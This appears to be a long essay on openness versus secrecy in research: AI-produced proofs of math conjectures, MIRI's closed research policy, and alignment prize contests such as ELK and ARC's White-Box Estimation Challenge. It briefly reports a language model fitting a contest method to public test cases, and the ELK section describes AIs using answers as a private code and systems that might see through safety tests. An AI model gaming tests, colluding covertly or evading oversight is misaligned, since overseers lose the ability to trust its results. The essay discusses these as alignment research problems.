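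The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture went more smoothly. It concerns polynomials in *n* bits whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in the value when you flip that bit, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ matters only when *x*₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. The conjecture is that if the value varies much at all, some bit has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. PSI's bound is about 1/*d*⁶, where *d* is the polynomial's degree.

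This matters for quantum computing because a quantum computer that reads its input *T* times answers "yes" with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the polynomial is nearly constant. It can then estimate the probability that the quantum computer would answer "yes". So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

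PSI's system found a proof on the third day of its run. AI wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean proof, while Turturean reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026). Like Wiles, the system relied on published work, and the company credits ideas by mathematicians including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer.

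PSI also showed the proof to some outsiders early. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he knew about it for several weeks. Four researchers, then all at Stanford, who had settled a special case in August read the full proof before it was announced, and their exposition was online within two days of the announcement. Some graduate students had built their research around the conjecture, and any who weren't told and were still working on it in those weeks were trying to prove something that had already been proved.

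### Checking 17 million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis states that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on one line. Alpöge's proof, which consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, was much harder to read than PSI's, but outsiders confirmed it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Experts had vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. The developers of two of these checkers had formally proved that their checkers can't accept a false proof.

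By comparison, Perelman's readers needed three and a half years, but by the end they understood his proof, and the Lean check produced no such understanding. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own successful checks and started a guide for human readers. His draft of November 22 already had 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Three days later a shortened version of the Lean proof appeared, which may make the guide easier to write.

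These cases are weak evidence about whether secrecy helped, because the companies had models that nobody else could use. An open project with the same models might have done as well. Secrecy seems to have caused some duplication. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's bound was slightly stronger. A second proof can be useful if its method is new, but if the companies had shared their progress, they could have decided whether to pursue one.

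The selection problem applies here too. When the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, Aaronson assumed that the company had tried it and failed, but he had no way to know. A company can easily log every problem it gives to a model, unlike a mathematician working alone. If it published the full list, outsiders could calculate a success rate for closed work, perhaps for the first time.

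### Is solving enough?

On September 11, the day Minzer heard the rumors, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself and James Maynard, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". In their view, a famous problem was useful because its solution usually brought new methods, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. They object that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or properly cited earlier work.

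This view is older than AI. William Thurston, whose geometrization conjecture Perelman also proved, wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). Wiles's proof fits this view well because, within a few years, Taylor and three others had extended his methods to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers, which by then mattered more to number theorists than Fermat's equation did.

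Tim Gowers, who started the Polymath projects, declined to sign the Fields medallists' letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found that the differences for *n*th powers always end in a constant row of *n*!, and this later helped him understand polynomials better. So he agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. But he doesn't think that the mathematicians who want understanding mainly in order to solve problems are wrong.

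In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested, so a verified machine proof adds to what they can use. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish.

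People can also come to understand a machine's proof afterward. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Within a week of the announcement, researchers had adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder reports in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The exposition of PSI's proof is another example. These cases counter the strongest version of the medalists' worry, that machine proofs would teach people nothing, but they don't show that people's understanding will keep up when one company releases 372 results in a day. Understanding came quickly for PSI's proof partly because four people had just spent months on a related problem, and fewer people will do that if they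 expect a machine to solve the problem first.

### When the answer is a concept

For a theorem, the dispute is partly about taste, because someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can trust the checkers. But even someone who only wants a solution to ELK needs to understand it.

Suppose a company announces that its agents have solved ELK in secret, with a definition of what a model knows and a Lean proof that a certain training method always produces a reporter that is honest by that definition. Outsiders could confirm the proof in a day, but nobody would have vetted the definition beforehand, whereas experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders would have to look for predictors for which the definition fails. That search would be more like the summer Katz spent checking Wiles's manuscript than like compiling code, and it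 couldn't start until the company published.

The company could offer an AI model to explain the definition, as Astra explained OpenAI's paper to Moshkovitz. If Astra had misled her about the Unique Games proof, Lean's separate check would still have shown that the theorem was true. Reviewers of an ELK solution would have no such check, so they would be relying on a model to report honestly what it knows while they judged a method for getting models to do that.

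## MIRI's closed research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has already tried to find new concepts for AI alignment in private. According to its January 2024 strategy update, its founders started it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the nonprofit turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on *agent foundations*, the theory of how an AI could reason about itself and about a world much larger than it is, and published that research. In 2017 it began a different line of work, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private.

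MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, no other AI research organization had gone this far. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

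The private work aimed to replace gradient descent, the standard way to train AI, with methods that people could understand from the start. Soares calls its goal *deconfusion*, which means becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. ELK needs something similar because nobody has a usable definition of what a model knows.

### What MIRI published while it was open

MIRI's best-known result from the open years is probably logical induction. Standard probability theory assumes that you already know every logical consequence of your beliefs, so it gives the true trillionth digit of pi a probability of 1, even if you haven't calculated it and it seems reasonable to give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Logical induction avoids this assumption by using an imaginary market in contracts, each of which pays $1 if some mathematical statement is true. The algorithm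 sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits. The prices then behave like sensible probabilities, often long before anybody has a proof.

MIRI also worked on decision theory. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The players could be programs that read each other's code, and each could be written to cooperate if it can prove that the other will, and to betray otherwise. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Neither would cooperate with a program that always betrays.

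Soares doesn't claim that engineers use these results. He values logical induction because, a few years earlier, MIRI's researchers couldn't write down any theory of how to assign such probabilities.

### Could the ideas have helped build dangerous AI?

Soares argues that MIRI's ideas could be dangerous to publish. They might be harmless, like interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. The square root of [4, 9], for example, is [2, 3]. This keeps rounding errors within known limits but makes no calculation faster, so publishing it wouldn't help anybody build a more powerful system. MIRI's ideas might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI has, so Soares favors delaying publication,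 possibly for a very long time.

Soares conceded that the argument mattered less if powerful AI was close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. That now seems to have been the case. Deep learning advanced without MIRI's alternative, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of its staff think that dangerous AI might need few further algorithmic advances, or none. In hindsight, secrecy probably prevented little harm. But Soares could not have known this in 2018, and he said he didn't want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI was near.

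Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI in 2022 and 2023, later gave rough estimates of the risk in the comments under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a public dialogue about his time there. He guessed that Soares's way of thinking had a 15% chance of being useful to people building more capable AI. If it was useful, he put the chance of it spreading to them at 15% if his group was careful, and 50% if the group talked to many people without publishing. These guesses imply an overall risk of about 2% in the first case and 7.5% in the second.

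Suppose such a leak would do as much harm as a breakthrough in alignment would do good. If the ideas have a 15% chance of being useful for building AI, free conversation adds about 5 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the group's chance of a breakthrough by at least as much. A group with a 2% chance would gain only 4 points even if outside advice tripled its chances. But if the ideas have only a 1% chance of being useful, free conversation adds about a third of a point of risk, and the same advice would be well worth having. It's very hard to tell a 15% chance from a 1% chance for a claim like this, so the argument can support either secrecy or openness.

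### Thinking freely

Soares also argues that researchers who expect to publish censor themselves. Almost any idea about alignment might help someone build more capable AI, and checking takes time, so they avoid ideas they haven't checked. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely and that their brainstorming went further at closed retreats, where everybody knew nothing would leave the room. Under the policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea without considering its dangers until they wanted to share it outside MIRI.

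The claim is plausible, and an open project offers some support for it. James Maynard thought he posted more half-formed ideas to Polymath8 because he didn't realize how many people were reading. But MIRI's evidence is its researchers' own impressions, and a retreat changes more than who will hear about an idea. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) attributes much of the energy of small research retreats to their novelty and limited length. Many staff also felt that research went faster when they lived together in quiet rural areas during the pandemic. Good company and few distractions might therefore explain part of what Soares noticed.

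MIRI was also cautious before it closed its research. Anna Salamon, one of its board members, recalls in Soares's post that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. An organization can check a finished result for danger this way without keeping its research secret by default.

The policy can free people to think aloud only if they can talk to their own colleagues. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from Kwa's group because he thought the ideas were too close to insights about capabilities. The group could share its own ideas with outsiders but needed Soares's approval to share his, and many ideas came partly from both. Before sharing anything, the group would have needed a long conversation about where each insight had come from. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

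Soares replied in the comments that he had left these decisions to Vivek Hebbar, who had brought the group together, and that the other members may not have understood this. Kwa then corrected his account to say that Soares had insisted on confidentiality in only a couple of cases. The group seems to have followed a stricter rule than Soares intended. A confidentiality rule that isn't clearly written down can cause the same inhibition that MIRI's policy was supposed to remove.

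### Saving the time it takes to explain

Soares's remaining argument is that explaining half-formed ideas takes time and effort, while few people wanted MIRI's explanations and many of those who read its papers misunderstood their purpose. He compares MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce the observations to a few equations.

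But Maxwell found those equations by reading Faraday's work, as Soares points out. If Faraday had kept his notes private until he had distilled them himself, Maxwell could not have done so for him. Soares also observes that new concepts often come from small communities, which is a reason to keep a team small, but a small team can still publish its notes.

Writing can also be part of the research. Soares says that writing the logical induction paper left the researchers less confused. And staff can avoid most of the effort of writing papers without keeping their work secret, by posting rough notes as Polymath participants did. His argument is much stronger against spending months on a polished paper that nobody will use than against sharing unfinished work.

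### "Largely failed"

Soares predicted in 2018 that the policy would bring "a significant net speed-up" in research, and wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new work to die soon. In MIRI's December 2020 update, he wrote that the project had "at this point, largely failed." He said neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly for the time they thought was left.

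Secrecy wasn't enough to make the work succeed. The prediction that it would speed up the work could still be right, because progress might have been even slower in public.

One private result was apparently more successful. In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the *tiling agents* problem. An AI that designs its own successor needs a reason to trust the successor's reasoning. If the AI acts only on what it can prove, Löb's theorem limits that trust, because a consistent mathematical system can't prove in general that everything it proves is true. The AI might then be able to approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own. Soares promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually," and in its 2018 fundraising post MIRI ranked the result above its recent published results. The paper isn't among the public work described in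 the December 2020 update, and without it nobody outside MIRI can judge how good the solution was.

MIRI still published some research under the policy. Evan Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI had agreed to make an exception for his agenda, and in 2020 he published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe AI. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI supported, worked in public on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering. Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as something to derive rather than assume.

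MIRI's public research therefore seems to have gone better than its private research, both before and after 2018. But the two had different goals. Soares judged the private project by whether it could lead to AI that people could align, and MIRI's open work hasn't passed that test either. Publication dates can also mislead. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announces a 2019 paper by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs with limited computing power, but Critch wrote the first version before the policy. MIRI also warns that its public work is generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

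By January 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its main priorities. It wrote in an update that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that there had not been much progress so far, relative to what the problem requires, "including at MIRI". MIRI didn't blame secrecy, and it was also pessimistic about groups that publish nearly everything. If it is right about those groups, its own failure may be stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that secrecy was a mistake.

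### Kwa's year at MIRI

The fullest inside account comes from the group that Kwa joined in September 2022, with Hebbar and Peter Barnett. Three others joined later. Soares met with them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. Their first topic was Soares's idea of a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't. They later tried to understand idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. Most of the time, they examined a problem for a few days to a few months, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it.

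Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, gives a typical example. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing the meaning of its goal. He started with an agent whose picture of the world was a Bayes net, so that it could replace one part with a more detailed version and leave the rest alone. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that required the agent to model its own future planning, which led the group back to problems MIRI had studied in its open years. Gillen came to understand why that earlier work mattered, but he says the exercise produced no insight new to other people.

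Kwa was disappointed with the group's output. He blames its inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. He also thinks the group was too secretive, because it badly needed advice and its ideas were probably not dangerous, given that it was stuck. When the group finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, he pointed out many problems. Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa suggests working in public until the results start to look impressive, and then going private. This seems sensible if breakthroughs rarely arrive all at once, but it would fail if a single early idea were dangerous.

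Kwa had joined partly because he thought Soares might understand ways alignment could fail that everyone else was neglecting. But the Alignment Research Center was already thinking about them, including the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, which it had described in its 2021 report on ELK. So at least part of what the group hoped to learn in private was already available.

Other members were more positive. Gillen thought the confidentiality rules were basically reasonable, and said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life. He still considered the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and estimated that communication problems had roughly halved its speed. Barnett placed himself between Kwa and Gillen. Hebbar was still excited about a direction he had started pursuing that June, and said he wouldn't have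 found it without Soares.

Soares responded that he had never offered the group much of his time. He had been happy to fund it but reluctant to mentor it, and agreed to do so occasionally after Hebbar pressed him. Kwa agrees that the group would not have done better without him. With a busy mentor and mostly inexperienced members, it might well have struggled under any rules about sharing.

These accounts also come from people who were willing to speak. One of the interviewers had heard former employees complain that they had to build one piece of a project without knowing what it was for, and Kwa had heard similar complaints. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she had said little publicly about her time there, largely because she was afraid. She left before the 2018 policy, so the policy can't have caused her fear,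 but her account suggests that public testimony about MIRI may be incomplete.

### Judging work that nobody can read

In late 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. A commenter on MIRI's post asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over the last several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested giving the hours of work, the type of project and whether it was still going. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI didn't publish full lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one in detail, not because it feared speeding up AI. He accepted that some donors would reasonably give their money elsewhere.

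Another commenter asked which projects had succeeded and which failures had been justifiable. Speaking for himself, Sabien called the agent foundations work a clear success. He thought the big research push had been the right bet, although it "resulted in (essentially) nothing". He also said MIRI's staff seem well calibrated when they estimate a project's chances. Donors can't check this without seeing the estimates and the outcomes. The dates of the push are also hard to establish from outside, since Sabien puts it in 2020 and 2021, while MIRI's own updates put it between 2017 and 2020.

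Donors can learn little from a closed program's silence. Suppose they think a program has a 20% chance of going well, and that an open program publishes something impressive within two years 80% of the time if it is going well and 20% of the time if it isn't. Two years of silence from an open program should then lower their estimate to about 6%. For a closed program, the publication rates might be 10% and 2%, and the same silence would lower the estimate only to about 19%. Donors to a closed program therefore have to rely almost entirely on what the staff tell them. MIRI deserves some credit for announcing the failure of its main project when it could have kept quiet.

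Soares had expected the policy to have substantial costs, which he listed in 2018. The evidence on them is mixed.

| Expected cost | What happened |
|---|---|
| Harder to attract and assess researchers | Unclear, though MIRI made an exception for at least one new researcher |
| Slower progress for outsiders | Nobody outside can tell without seeing the private work |
| Less feedback | Kwa's group heard serious criticism late |
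| Harder to raise money | MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, but some later donors wanted more information |
| Effort spent on keeping secrets | Kwa's group was often unsure what it could share |

*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, including matching funds, a little over half the target but the strongest result in MIRI's history. This doesn't settle the question about money, because by then MIRI was raising money mainly for public communication and policy, and donors could read its book.

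The data Clark hoped for are thin. MIRI changed its topic and its openness at almost the same time, and no similar open organization was working on the same ideas. Conjecture, another alignment organization, has published a policy for handling information that could speed up AI, but the policy alone provides no results to compare with MIRI's. MIRI's case is weak evidence about whether secrecy slows research, and somewhat better evidence that a confused group can suffer from a lack of outside criticism. It gives no reason to expect that closing a team will produce a missing concept, such as a definition of knowledge for ELK.

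Secrecy can also keep other researchers from learning from a failure. When Polymath5 stalled, its notes stayed online, and Terence Tao used one of its arguments to solve the problem three years later. According to MIRI's December 2020 update, many people there, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the abandoned project. An outsider who wanted to continue the work would have to start again, without knowing what MIRI had tried or why it hadn't worked.

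## Prize contests for alignment problems

Thomas Kwa's group at MIRI heard serious outside criticism only after months of private work. A prize contest invites outsiders from the start, but the organizers then need a way to judge their ideas. In early 2022, staff at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used their own discretion to judge proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In 2026, ARC set a different problem and used a program to score every entry.

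### What earned money in the ELK contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for a strategy that handled every published counterexample. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or would take a new idea to break. ARC could award amounts in between for promising ideas it already had, new counterexamples, or entries that clarified the problem in some other way.

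ARC paid for ideas it already had partly because it wanted to teach people enough about the problem that they could start contributing. For the same reason, it answered beginners' questions in public and offered to tell people whether a rough outline was on track. It also paid $11,000 for four proposals that people had made before the contest.

The published counterexamples amounted to nine features of a possible world. A strategy had to work in a world with all nine, or its author had to argue that some were impossible or contradicted one another. These features and the later counterexamples ruled out many approaches that sound reasonable at first.

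| Approach | Why it might work | World in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Train on tampering that people can detect | The reporter may learn to recognize tampering in general | Undetectable tampering has nothing in common with the detectable kind that a person could understand |
| Take further actions to check on the diamond | A second look could expose a fake | The thief has replaced the camera feed and the controls with a convincing simulation |
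| Penalize reporters that rely on what the predictor works out late | The predictor may locate the diamond before it works out what people will believe | The predictor sometimes foresees the human belief first |
| Reward reporters whose answers help another AI | The other AI needs facts, not human opinions | The two AIs use the answers as a private code |
| Penalize reporters that work with many predictors | A human simulator needs only the footage, which any good predictor supplies | The simulator depends on quirks of one predictor |

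The third row is the least obvious. Suppose a thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor can immediately compute that people will think the diamond is safe, but it may need much more computation to determine whether the thief then opened the case. A reporter that reads only the early results would report what people believe rather than whether the diamond is safe.

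ARC suspected that better training data would never be enough and that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure, so it held proposals based only on the model's behavior to a higher standard. This probably saved its staff time, but it also means the judges had a view about what kind of solution would work before they read the entries.

### What $274,000 bought

The first round covered entries up to January 14. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, its staff evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, although the list of winners names only seven. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks. Another $15,000 would have gone to Holden Karnofsky, who was ineligible because he sat on the center's board.

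By the end, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal received. More than a quarter of the proposals won a prize or an honorable mention, but none won the top prize of $50,000, apparently because none met ARC's standard for it.

Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the entries overlapped more than it had expected. When entries share a way of thinking, a sponsor gains much less from 197 of them than it would from 197 independent ones.

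The contest may have done better at finding people. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another with Holly Mandel. He later joined ARC and helped organize its 2026 contest. He might have joined anyway, and one case is weak evidence about the other winners. ARC's judges may also have favored people who already thought as they did, since Karnofsky and Hilton both had ties to ARC or later acquired them. Without an independent test of the proposals, outsiders can't tell whether the judges chose good proposals or ones that matched their own views.

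One recipient of a retroactive prize suggested that ARC give 25% of it to Scott Viteri, because he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to come up with his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. He got the 25% from the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If the idea is worth 1, the recipient's contribution alone is worth 0.5 and Viteri's comment alone is worth 0. Viteri therefore adds 0 if he comes first and 0.5 if he comes second, for an average of 0.25. The recipient believed that ARC did transfer the money. Viteri also won $10,000 for a full proposal.

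This was generous, and the rules didn't require it. A contest that pays for complete proposals gives people a reason to save a useful remark for their own entry instead of posting it as a comment. ARC reduced the problem by posting some recurring ideas with attribution, but entrants submitted their proposals privately, and most couldn't read the others until after the deadline.

### Two other prizes judged by experts

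The AI Alignment Prize was less specific. Its organizers, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano, asked for any work that advanced alignment. In January 2018 they divided $15,000 among six winners, chosen from more than 40 entries. The top prize of $5,000 went to Scott Garrabrant of MIRI for a classification of the ways a measure can stop tracking a goal once somebody optimizes for that measure. Garrabrant already worked on alignment for a living, so he might well have written it without a prize.

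The Alignment Awards, which named their winners in 2023, set two problems: how to prevent an AI that behaves well in training from pursuing a different goal elsewhere, and how to build a capable AI that doesn't resist being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley was among the winners, for his work on shutdown. Like ELK, both problems lack a test that certifies a solution.

### A contest that a program could score

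By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought it could make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes ARC's earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its research. The new contest concerned a question ARC was already working on, whether a program can predict a neural network's average output more accurately from its weights than by running the network on a sample of inputs.

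The question matters to ARC because ARC eventually wants to know whether an AI would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the AI on many test inputs may not reveal this, since a very intelligent system might not be fooled by the tests. ARC hopes to work out the answer from the AI's weights instead, and is starting with small networks with random weights.

Each layer of these networks multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds up the results for each neuron, and replaces negative totals with zero. If a neuron in the first layer has two inputs, weighted 3 and 4, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables, then its total is normal with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing negative totals with zero gives an average of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This formula is exact and takes almost no computation, whereas averaging over 10,000 random inputs would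 typically give an error of about 0.03.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. One approach, *cumulant propagation*, carries summary statistics from layer to layer. These statistics start with averages and covariances, followed by third cumulants, which measure how lopsided the distribution is. Each layer adds approximation error, which accumulates. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that such methods beat sampling on networks with four layers, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation.

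AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, ran this one with ARC. Its grader gives each program a budget of arithmetic operations and computes

score = (squared error) × max(*f*, computation used / budget)

A lower score is better. The floor *f*, which was 0.1 in Phase 2, stops a program from winning just by using very little compute. If a program goes over budget on a network, the grader replaces its answer for that network with zeros. The grader compares answers with averages over a sample too large for any entrant to reproduce, and the final ranking uses previously unseen networks.

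The contest had a warm-up and two phases with prizes (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026; *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network, in billions of operations | 68 | 272 | 2,199 |
| Prizes for the best scores | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
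| Prize for the best idea | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Entrants could use any method, including sampling. But ARC strongly expected that the best possible ones would avoid sampling entirely.

### Sampling does better than expected

In Phase 1, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. Plain sampling can't improve its score by using more inputs. If each input takes *c* operations and the output has variance *V*, a sample of *N* inputs has a squared error of about *V*/*N* and uses *cN* operations. With a budget of *B*, the score is (*V*/*N*) × (*cN*/*B*) = *Vc*/*B*, so *N* cancels out as long as the program stays above the floor. Participants therefore had to use fewer operations per input or make each input more informative.

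Many neurons in a given network almost always output zero, so participants saved computation by having their programs find these neurons in a small trial run and skip them afterwards. They also made the inputs more informative. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so a program can account for an input's length exactly and needs to sample only directions. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048, made of 129 groups, each with 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. With this set, one team measured about a third of the error that random inputs gave.

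The participant jamesrahenry surveyed the published methods in *A technique census of Phase 1*, posted on August 13, 2026. In an update five days later, jamesrahenry counted four independent builds of the complete set of directions. Five participants had also separately measured the same obstacle to cumulant propagation in deep networks. The repetition made the result more believable, but in a project that shared its work daily, one measurement might have been enough, and the other four participants could have tried something else.

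The participants may not have been very independent, though. Nearly all of them used language models, and one suggested that the models had led people to similar constructions. That would fit the experiments in which copies of a model concentrated on a few families of methods. A simpler explanation is that the set of directions was an unusually good choice, and we can't tell from the contest which explanation is right.

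There is strong evidence that it was. Kellen Heraty, one of the four builders, proved that in an idealized version of the problem no fixed set of that size could do more than about 0.02% better, provided that none of its directions counts negatively. He derived the proof after submitting his program, so it didn't improve his score, but it gave others a reason to stop looking for a better set of that kind.

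### Who shared, and when

Most of the leaders did not publish their methods. One participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented. About ten entries on the public leaderboard scored better than the best one with a public write-up. The census's explanation is that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing".

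The explanation is plausible, because an entrant who publishes a winning method during a contest lets everyone else submit it. But the evidence doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Some people may have stayed silent because they had nothing to explain or disliked writing. The census would also have missed write-ups sent privately. It missed parts of the public methods too, since some participants published only what they were willing to give away. The census's author, for example, withheld a sampling method during the competition.

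The prize for ideas brought out a lot of work, but late. Fourteen more discussions and reports appeared between August 14 and 18, around the write-up deadline and after participants could no longer submit programs for Phase 1. Because people could still use the write-ups in Phase 2, this resembles the TopCoder group that worked in private for a week and then opened its code. One team spent its first day of Phase 2 on a set of 131,585 inputs that took too much compute to run. After reading the census, the team realized why everyone else had sampled only directions and posted an explanation.

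A few participants shared work that was very useful to others. A participant called keenanpepper published large datasets of precomputed network statistics during the contest, and at least three teams tested their methods on them. The census calls these datasets its most important artifact, although they were not an entry and could not win a prize for the best score. AIcrowd offered separate community prizes of $500 to $5,000 for such contributions. Another participant combined one team's published way of skipping neurons with a related set of directions. The combined method had 29% less error than the best previously published entry.

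The score also gave people a reason to look for weaknesses in the grader. ARC had warned that anyone could hack the program that counted operations. One participant found that it undercounted a certain operation by about half, told the organizers, and left the affected entry out of the final selection. Another participant found that a language model had fitted its method to the public test cases. Two entries at the top of the leaderboard had errors too small for any published technique to explain, and both disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the submissions.

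The entry that then took first place had an error about a fifth that of the sets of 66,048 directions, using a similar amount of computation. Heraty's theorem implies that it probably used a method outside the class he studied, such as weighting some directions negatively or adapting them to each network. The entry's author had published nothing about it by August 18.

This silence may be temporary. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), winners must release their code under an open-source license or forfeit the prize. A score prize can therefore make the top few entrants publish, but only at the end, and those who finish just below them can keep their methods private.

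### New networks, new leaders

ARC and AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2. AIcrowd said this was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Measurements by jamesrahenry suggest that this should work. On networks with 64 neurons per layer, a basic non-sampling method loses its advantage over plain sampling before 24 layers. With 1,024 neurons per layer, it keeps its advantage to at least about 48 layers. The Phase 1 networks were close to the point where the two methods do equally well, so a clever version of sampling could outperform the non-sampling method.

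The rules also became stricter. In Phase 1, a program could do arithmetic that the counter didn't record, and AIcrowd counted the time against it instead. In Phase 2, every calculation had to go through the counter. AIcrowd also cut the submission limit from 50 per team per day to 10, which limits how much an entrant can learn about the grader by trial and error.

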